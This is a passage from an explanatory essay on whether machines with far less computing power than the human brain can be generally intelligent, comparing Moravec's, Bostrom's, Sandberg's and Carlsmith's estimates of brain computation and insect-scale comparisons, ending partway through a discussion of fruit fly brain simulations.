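# Whether machines with far less computing power than the brain can be generally intelligent

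## The argument and the quantities it compares

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s with the hope that computers would soon reason, translate and see as people do. By the 1970s and 1980s most of those hopes had failed and progress had almost stopped. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) attributed the failures to hardware that "was simply not powerful enough". He wrote that computers of the 1970s had about as much computing power as an insect and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". He estimated that human-like performance would need at least a hundred million times the computing power that AI researchers had then, and thought that such hardware would probably exist by 2025. Because this hardware would remove the cause of the earlier failures, he saw them as no reason to think that AI would never succeed.

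Bostrom took the comparison with insects from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a web page for a forthcoming book, Moravec described AI as "stuck at insect brainpower of 1 MIPS" (a million instructions per second) for several decades. He had already argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the computers of the day were about a million times weaker than nervous systems, and offered this gap as "a reason for disappointing progress". He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, which widened the gap to a factor of a hundred million.

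Neither man numbered his steps. Put in order, with B standing for the computing power of a human brain, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Human-like performance needs about B operations per second.
2. AI programs from 1960 to 1990 had about a million operations per second, which is the scale of an insect's nervous system.
3. A machine cannot be much more flexible in its behaviour than nervous systems of equal computing power.
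4. The failures of those decades therefore say little about whether AI is feasible.
5. Hardware will reach B at a foreseeable date.
6. The software will follow soon after.

Premises 1 to 3 explain the past, and Bostrom wanted to conclude step 4 from them. Premises 5 and 6 are predictions. The two halves have little in common besides the quantity B, so a reader can accept the explanation and still reject the predictions.

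Bostrom leaves premise 3 unstated. He notes that machines have insect-like power and insect-level intelligence, but the first explains the second only if some rule relates power to flexibility. Moravec had tried to supply that rule from zoology. In his 1976 essay, he matched the number of nerve cells in an animal to the richness of what it does: about a hundred for most animals that stay fixed in one place, a thousand for slugs and worms, a million for the "fast and interesting, but stereotyped" behaviour of a bee, a billion for vision that forms images, and a hundred billion for animals near human intelligence. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, extended the comparison to machines. He thought the best computer-controlled robots of the day resembled the simpler invertebrates, and that a thousandfold increase in power would make reptile-like competence possible. He fairly called this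 "a loose parallel", since a pattern among animals shows what evolution did with a given number of nerve cells, which is far from proving that an engineer could do no better.

Step 4 is a modest conclusion, and it can hold even if weak hardware did not cause the early failures. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), treats the brain as "a single not-very-useful data point", because the computing power an AI needs depends on how well its builders understand thinking and falls as they learn more. If McCarthy was right, the early researchers lacked ideas, and since people can find ideas, their failure still gives no ground for calling AI impossible. It does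 weaken the forecast, because people can project a date from the growth of computing power but have no comparable trend for the discovery of ideas. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought the arrival of human-level AI unpredictable.

The prediction therefore depends mostly on premise 6. Moravec defended it in 1976 with the history of flight. He argued that an aircraft without enough power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get off the ground, whereas with enough power "a shingle will fly", and builders then learn the finer points of aerodynamics from machines that already fly badly. Fast computers would likewise let AI researchers try out wasteful methods and improve the ones that worked. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in power,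 but he called "simply false" Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. Bostrom relied on neuroscience instead. He expected researchers to learn enough about the brain's learning rules and initial wiring to imitate them within about fifteen years, an estimate he called a "wild guess". In a 2008 postscript, he gave less than even odds to superintelligence by 2033.

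### Operations, instructions and FLOP

An operation is whatever step an analysis treats as basic. Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, defines an operation as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer can carry out. Moravec counted instructions, which are single commands to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. His unit was MIPS, or million instructions per second.

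More recent writers count FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation in a job, while FLOP/s measures how much is done per second, a difference like that between litres and litres per second. Confusing the two can make a comparison between a brain and a machine meaningless.

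Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the brain at 100 million MIPS. One MIPS is 10^6 instructions per second, so this is 10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 instructions per second. Bostrom writes the same figure as 100 Tops, where one Top is 10^12 operations per second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, because an old machine might need several instructions for one floating-point calculation, while a modern chip can perform many such calculations with a single instruction. The difference matters little for this argument, since Bostrom's own range for B, from 10^14 to 10^17, spans a factor of a thousand.

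A computer needs adequate memory and communication as well as speed. Carlsmith points out that a processor sits idle if the machine cannot store the information it needs or move that information fast enough, and his estimates assume that it can do both. A computer with a theoretical speed of B may therefore run well below B in practice.

Two more quantities matter for machines that learn. Running compute is the number of calculations per second a finished system needs to act. Training compute is the total number of calculations needed to train it on data. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The developer trains the program once, while a user who wants ten pictures classified every second needs running compute of 10^11 FLOP/s.

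B estimates running compute, the computation a brain does each second while it sees, moves and thinks. It excludes the computation needed to produce a mind. Moravec anticipated this distinction. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power that a robot could carry, to do the learning and then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

ResNet-152 is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units and loosely modelled on nerve tissue. It stores what it has learned in parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A synapse is a connection through which one nerve cell signals to another. Learning alters synapses somewhat as training alters parameters, so writers often compare the number of synapses in a brain with the number of parameters in a network. This comparison is mainly about storage. Moravec, for instance, put the memory of each synapse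 at about one byte and estimated the brain's speed separately.

### Flexible general intelligence

Premise 3 concerns flexibility, which no unit in the previous paragraphs measures. Flexible general intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform well across many unfamiliar kinds of task, as people do. Similar definitions are common in the literature. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes their summary and emphasizes learning. It treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a designer can give it almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

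Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would have served for many other pursuits. We can therefore safely infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, but not from a program's, because the program did not acquire its skill that way. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers who wrote the program and regards the program as their product. McCarthy reached a similar conclusion from how chess programs work, since they use only some of a human player's intellectual mechanisms and make up for the rest with enormous amounts of calculation.

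Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when it was evaluating chess moves, thanks to chips that could do nothing else, but at only about 1,000 MIPS for general purposes. He still used its victory to support his estimate of the brain's computing power, reasoning that Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This support is weak because the fraction is a guess and the power needed to win at chess depends on the program as much as on the opponent.

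Success at one task on very little hardware is not good evidence against the argument either. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as remarking that superhuman chess takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Even if that is right, it doesn't refute premise 3, because a system that plays only chess lacks the flexibility of a person or even an insect. A counterexample would have to learn many unfamiliar tasks on hardware that is too weak according to the premise.

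### Enough power and required power

The hardware explanation and the brain-scale requirement are easy to confuse. The hardware explanation is that past AI failed largely because its computers were too weak. The brain-scale requirement is that any mind needs roughly the human brain's computing power to have flexible general intelligence.

Suppose a thousandth of B, roughly the computing power of a mouse's brain, were enough. On Moravec's figure for B, that is 10^11 operations per second. The brain-scale requirement would then be false, but this would not weaken the hardware explanation, because the AI programs of 1975, with 10^6 operations per second, would still have had a hundred thousand times too little computing power. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Christiano finds a similar case conceivable, in which a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would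 outcompete people at both.

The connection is closer in the other direction, because if B really is a minimum, no program of 1975 could have been generally intelligent, however good the ideas behind it. But that doesn't explain why AI had hardly improved, since a machine can improve from year to year while still falling short of human ability. Bostrom saw that this needed a separate explanation and borrowed Moravec's, which was that research budgets per machine shrank about as fast as computing became cheaper, so the power available to an AI program stayed about the same.

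The brain shows that its amount of computing power is enough for general intelligence when organised well, but it doesn't show that a smaller amount would fail. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. But he warns that none of his methods directly estimates the minimum, since the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's way.

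Byrnes points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more computation. Someone who knew only how much computation the simulation takes would badly overestimate how much multiplication needs. An estimate of the computation needed for intelligence could go wrong in the same way if it starts from the activity of nerve cells.

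Moravec came close to conceding this. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he allowed that humanlike programs, written in a highly abstract way, might be possible on existing computers, though finding them could take world-class geniuses whole lifetimes. He said the most efficient such programs might equally well need many times more computing power than those machines had. Bostrom accepted that very advanced optimisation could lower the requirement, but judged that the entry level "would probably not be less than" about 10^14 operations per second. Premise 1 is therefore a judgement about what engineers are likely to manage, and neither man derived a lower limit.

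The practical requirement could also lie above B. Byrnes describes, and mostly rejects, the view that evolution packed the brain with so much finely tuned machinery that engineers will need more computing power than the brain has for a long time to come. Hardware that is sufficient in principle also needs software, which someone has to write or train. McCarthy raised this objection in 1976, when he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful as those of the day, a thousand times the power Moravec thought necessary.

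## How much computation a human brain performs

Nobody can measure a brain's computing power directly, because nobody knows which of its physical events are steps in a calculation. Every estimate of B therefore converts something measurable, such as a volume of tissue or a number of synapses, into computer operations. Moravec and Bostrom used different conversions and got figures a thousand times apart.

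### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists know roughly what it does, and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. As Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a draft book chapter, describes it, a human retina contains about 100 million neurons, or nerve cells. About a million fibres run from it to the brain, and each one signals differences in light intensity, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. Moravec treated each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement. The retina gets through about ten images a second, and the vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching a retina would therefore take

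10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying an estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's ratio of brain volume to retina volume is rough. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it covered a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain would be only 30,000 times as large, so his ratio implies an area of about a third of a square centimetre. An error of that size would change the answer by a factor of three. Much larger errors could come from the method's two main assumptions, that the vision program does everything useful that the retina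 does and that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina.

Moravec supported his figure with an argument from memory as well as Deep Blue's success at chess. A hundred trillion synapses at one byte each come to 100 million megabytes, and computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, which again suggests 100 million MIPS. This argument adds little support, because the ratio reflects what people find convenient in a computer. Moravec noted that video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, while automatic data libraries have many megabytes for each MIPS.

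Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

### Counting signals at synapses

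Bostrom counted signals instead. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses and makes the neurons on the other side more or less likely to fire. Bostrom multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17.

He calculated 10^17 operations per second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from background noise, and an efficient program would not need to repeat the work for every neuron in the pool.

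Bostrom explained the gap between his figure and Moravec's by this redundancy. His count allows 2.5 million operations per second for each neuron, enough to simulate every neuron individually. Moravec's 1,000 would be enough only if programmers could replace whole modules of a thousand neurons with code that has the same effect but needs less computation. Bostrom saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most high-level processing. If anything, he expected it to be less redundant, since evolution has probably optimised a basic task like edge detection more thoroughly. But programmers have to know what a module does before they can replace it. Bostrom warned that this knowledge might come only from building a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron, which would be too late for the replacements to help produce human-level AI.

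Redundancy may explain less of the gap than Bostrom thought, because his figure of 100 signals per second now looks far too high. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15, which is only 2.5 to 25 times Moravec's figure, so most of the thousandfold gap disappears even if no module is simplified.

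Another defense of the higher rate is that Bostrom also described it as the rate of a simulation with a time resolution of a hundredth of a second. A program that updates every synapse at every time step updates each one 100 times a second, however rarely the neurons fire. Carlsmith assumes that a good program could skip inactive synapses, and regards the difficulty of doing so as an engineering problem.

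In 2005 Bostrom added two estimates. One came from programs that reproduce the early stages of hearing, and it agreed with Moravec's 10^14. The other came from Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the entire brain, but that corresponds to only 10^10 neurons. With the 10^11 neurons of his original count, the figure should be about 2 × 10^20. Either number is a poor guide to how much computation intelligence requires, because neuroscientists build such models to study the chemistry and electricity of the cell, much of which may not matter to what the brain can do.

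### Sandberg's objections and Moravec's replies

The journal that published Moravec's article also published an exchange about it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the article's account of AI's history, while Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a study of brain emulation with Bostrom, concentrated on the retina. Sandberg thought the estimates of brain capacity were "fairly robust", but he doubted that the retina was a fair sample because it is highly optimised, repetitive in layout, and has to be flat to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which could have much more computing power.

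Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing computational equivalent for it. He thought 10^14 could be too high, because the retina has to be thin enough to be transparent and vision is so important that evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into the available space. He thought it could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there.

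Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because different tissues have different structures, and preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, so the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by these ratios gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, or 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure. Sandberg nevertheless wrote that Moravec's figure might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small", when by this calculation it is too large by that amount.

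In his reply, Moravec defended using volume to estimate computation but did not address the error. He argued that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice as large, so he expected evolution to get the most computation out of each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

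The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, shows how much this choice matters. By Carlsmith's figures, it holds about 69 billion neurons, or about 80 per cent of the brain's total, but takes up only about 10 per cent of the brain's volume and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. Most of its neurons have comparatively few synapses. Counting neurons would imply that the cerebellum does four fifths of the brain's computation, which is hard to believe when some people born without one have only mild intellectual impairments. Moravec had the stronger argument on this point, but volume may still be an inaccurate measure.

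Sandberg based his own estimate on cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons that he took to represent a single unit of thought. He divided the 30 billion cells of the cortex into roughly 10^8 columns and supposed that each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second, these links carry 10^16 spikes a second. If each spike takes one instruction, a computer would need 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The estimate is sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, and because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using this unrounded figure raises the total about ninefold, to nearly 10^17 spikes a second.

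Moravec rejected this approach because the amount of switching needed to produce a useful result depends on how the parts are connected, and the brain is limited to very slow components. In his words, "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". His own method also has a weakness, since it requires knowing what the final computation is, and nobody knows that for most of the brain.

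### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report, which sorts existing estimates by method. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts with the computation used by a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses physics to put an upper bound on the computation that the brain's energy supply could support, and the communication method bases its estimate on how fast the brain moves information around. Bostrom's synapse count is a mechanistic estimate, and Moravec's retina estimate is a functional one.

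Carlsmith gives most attention to the mechanistic method. He assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive every second. In the simplest model, each spike adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated, partly because their effect rises and decays over some milliseconds. One published estimate for computing this is 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

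A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But the model may have to recalculate the state of every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, while a synapse costs nothing until a spike arrives. The total depends on how much detail the model includes:

- The simple rule used in many artificial neural networks takes about 1 FLOP per step. With a step every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need about 10^13 FLOP/s.
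- A simplified neuron model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model contains more detail than the task requires and uses it as his upper figure. For learning he again allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, partly because the standard way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation in each pass, and partly because many of the changes in learning are slow. He counts learning among the method's largest uncertainties. Brains also signal through diffusing chemicals, direct electrical connections and perhaps glia,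 the cells that surround and support neurons. He doubts these signals add much to the total, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, or less clearly relevant to what the brain does.

Carlsmith's resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He admits that his choices of "low" and "high" are neither principled nor independent of each other. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that synapses require no computation between spikes. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, the starting figure would be 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any allowance for complications.

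The method could also give far too high an estimate, for the reason Byrnes illustrated with the pocket calculator. Carlsmith estimated the possible error by applying the method to the V100, a processor for AI work that has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate its power at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times higher than the actual figure of about 10^14. Carlsmith also cited evidence that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, which would favour Moravec's idea of imitating groups of neurons. He put this possibility at the top of his list for further investigation.

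#### Functional estimates

Most of the functional estimates that Carlsmith lists fall between 10^12 and 10^15 operations per second. The most direct argument for a low figure is a comparison that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published in 2019. Drexler took AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate between languages, and compared the computing power each one used with the share of the brain that such a task might occupy. In every comparison, a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s came out 10 to 1,000 times more powerful than the brain. Taken at face value, these ratios put the brain at 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded more cautiously that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity.

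Functional estimates start from working programs, so they don't require deciding which details of a neuron matter. But they depend on how much of the brain we assign to each task, and on whether that part of the brain does only what the program does. The visual cortex, for example, may do much more with an image than name the objects in it. For reasons like these, Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight, though he treats those based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

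Even the amount of computation the retina performs is less certain than Moravec supposed. His conversion works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the retina's million output cells. Some deep networks trained to predict the firing of such cells need millions of FLOP/s per cell or more. But much simpler models also do well, so the retina's task may not need that much computation. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a simple model whose predictions had an 80 per cent correlation with a real cell's response to a film. The cell's own responses to repeated showings correlated with each other at 85 to 90 per cent.

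#### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle in physics, which states that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2016 Sandberg divided this by a minimum of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure and got at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. His minimum appears too low, since the formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

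This figure limits how many bits a brain can erase. Converting it into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP to reproduce the effect of each erasure. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. He also cites a study that found synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the physical minimum for the information they handle.

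For the communication method, Carlsmith cites an estimate by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts treated the brain as a network and estimated that signals cross its connections between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 times per second. It found that a small sample of computers performed about 1.7 billion such crossings per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to calculation, it performs the equivalent of about 10^16 to a few times 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio, and Carlsmith did not vet these estimates.

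#### Carlsmith's judgement

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic range and thinks that, within that method, the considerations favouring lower numbers are stronger than those favouring higher ones. His central judgement is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he gives a probability below 10 per cent that a machine would need more than 10^21. These probabilities express his personal confidence, and they allow a considerable chance that the requirement lies between the two figures, which are six orders of magnitude apart.

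The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed, partly because they started from different defaults. Some started with simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence that more detail is necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that some of it can safely be left out. Neuroscientists cannot yet settle the matter even for very small brains. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

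### How complicated a single neuron is

The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine signals in ways more complicated than simple addition and can even produce their own spikes, so a single neuron might perform as much computation as a small network. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry every signal to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up.

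The neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure this complexity in a paper first circulated in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one type of large cortical neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith reports that the network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came from what these receptors do in the dendrites.

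Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is about 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range and two million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a measure of the brain's computing power. Beniaguev and his colleagues called their result an upper bound and thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. Their network also had to match the simulated cell very precisely, and nobody knows how much of that precision the brain uses. Predicting a thing can also take far more computation than the thing usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but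 cannot do a supercomputer's work. To avoid this problem, Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed trying to teach a living neuron a task that such a network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the report, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Dario Amodei, another adviser on the report and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a general argument that dendrites cannot add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A simple model adds them up, at 1,000 FLOP, and applies one non-linear step, such as a threshold, for which Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP, making 1,010 in total. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies one more.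 The total becomes 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP. A branching tree cannot have more non-linear steps than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total grows only about elevenfold.

This limit holds for a model that already uses one FLOP per synapse at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate is smaller because it counts computation only when a spike arrives. If the model had to recalculate dendritic branches every millisecond, whether or not spikes arrived, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise the estimate a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire.

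### The estimates compared

All these figures are for running compute, measured per second. Multiplying one by the length of a childhood gives a total that is relevant to a separate question, how much compute it takes to train a system. Moravec counted instructions, Bostrom counted bits and Carlsmith counts FLOP, so differences of less than a factor of ten between their figures mean little.

Most of the estimates describe how much computation would be enough, and less might also be enough. But Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum computation needed to match everything a brain can do is close to what the brain itself performs. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

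| Estimate | Operations per second | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10^14 | A vision program does all the retina's useful work, and the rest of the brain does as much per unit of volume |
| Retina scaled by Sandberg's neuron counts | 10^12 to 10^13 | Every neuron does as much useful work as a neuron in the retina |
| Bostrom, synapse count | 10^17 | Each synapse handles 100 signals a second, and each signal costs five operations |
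| Sandberg, links between columns | 10^16 | A column of 100 neurons is the basic unit, and each spike costs one instruction |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic range | 10^13 to 10^17 | Synapses cost nothing between spikes, and fairly simple neuron models are adequate |
| Drexler, comparison of tasks | 10^15 or less | AI systems do the same work as the parts of the brain assigned to each task |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to calculation |
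| Bostrom, Blue Brain scaled up | 2 × 10^19 | The program must simulate the cell's electrical behaviour in detail |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | 2 × 10^21 | Every neuron needs a seven-layer network to imitate it |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 | The brain works at the physical limit of efficiency, and each erased bit costs one FLOP to reproduce |

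## What insect-scale computing power means, and what animal brains show

Each estimate of the human brain's computing power implies a number of computer operations per amount of nerve tissue, and the same rate can be used to estimate the computing power of an insect's brain. Moravec used more than one such rate. Premise 2, that AI programs before 1990 had about as much computing power as an insect, is true at some rates and far from true at others.

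Moravec equated each neuron with 1,000 instructions per second, so he matched Navlab, a self-driving vehicle with 100 MIPS, to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. At that rate, a computer with 1 MIPS matches 1,000 neurons, a hundredth of a housefly's total. Moravec's 1976 list gave a thousand neurons to slugs and worms, so he overrated computers a hundredfold by his own arithmetic when he described 1 MIPS as "insect brainpower". Moravec (2000) changed the labels again when he reviewed the history of robots in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He called the performance of a 1980 Stanford robot "sluglike" and gave the 10-MIPS robots of the early 1990s the brainpower of "middling insects". He thought the personal computers of 1999, the best of which had nearly 1,000 MIPS, matched insect nervous systems.

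The figure of 1 MIPS does follow from Moravec's other conversion, by volume. His figures for the whole human brain give about 67 MIPS per cubic millimetre. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a fruit fly's brain and measured 0.0175 cubic millimetres of neuropil, the tissue in which neurons connect. Converting by volume therefore gives 1.2 MIPS, but converting by the brain's 139,255 neurons, at 1,000 instructions per second each, gives 139 MIPS. The two conversions agree for a human because Moravec derived the second from the first. They differ more than a hundredfold for a fly because its neurons are tiny and tightly packed. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, against less than one in the cortex of mammals. If synapses do most of the computing, a rate per unit of volume taken from a mammal underestimates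 an insect's computing power.

Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second, divided by 10^11 neurons, gives a million operations per second for each neuron, so by that estimate a 1-MIPS computer equals a single neuron. Carlsmith's range works out to between 0.1 and 100 FLOP/s per synapse. At that rate, the fly's brain, with about 130 million synapses, would need 13 million to 13 billion FLOP/s if its neurons fire about as often as human ones. The table below treats one FLOP as one instruction.

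| Conversion | Value of a fruit fly's brain | What a 1-MIPS computer matches |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by volume | 1.2 MIPS | Most of a fruit fly's brain |
| Moravec, by neuron | 139 MIPS | 1,000 neurons |
| Carlsmith's range, by synapse | 13 to 13,000 MIPS | 10,000 to 10 million synapses |
| Bostrom's upper estimate, by neuron | 139,000 MIPS | One neuron |

A honeybee has a larger brain than a fruit fly, with nearly a million neurons in roughly a cubic millimetre. Its computing power is equivalent to about 67 MIPS when estimated from brain volume and 1,000 MIPS when estimated from neuron count.

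The hardware explanation still holds, because the gap between the old computers and the human brain is the same whichever animal we compare the computers to. The comparison matters for premise 3, because Bostrom's pairing of insect-like power with insect-level intelligence could be evidence that power limits ability only if the machines really had an insect's power. If they had the power of a worm, or of one neuron, the match between power and ability was a coincidence of wording.

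### What simulations of the fly brain reproduce

The map of the fruit fly's brain comes from electron microscope images of thin slices. Software traced the neurons through the slices, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The map contains 54.5 million synapses between neurons of more than 8,400 types. With this brain, a fly can see, smell, hear, walk, fly, navigate, interact with other flies and form long-term memories.

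A wiring diagram of this kind, or connectome, allows a direct test. If insect-scale computing power were enough for an insect's abilities, a computer running the whole diagram should behave like a fly. Personal computers are now fast enough to run it. A recent model of a fly's brain and nerve cord has 11.75 million connections, and even an inefficient program that updated every one of them a thousand times a second would need only about 10^10 operations per second.

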